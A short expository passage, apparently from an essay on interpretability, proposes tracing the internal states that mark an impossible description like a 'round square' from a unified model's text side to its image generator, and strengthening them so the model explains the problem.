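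A round square needs a different test because no picture of one can be correct. Researchers could look in a unified model for the internal states that distinguish impossible descriptions from possible ones, and trace them from the text side to the generator. If the states disappear on the way, the generator has no signal that the description is impossible. If they reach the generator and the model still draws a square with rounded corners, strengthening the states might make it stop and explain the problem, provided its training gave it a way to decline.
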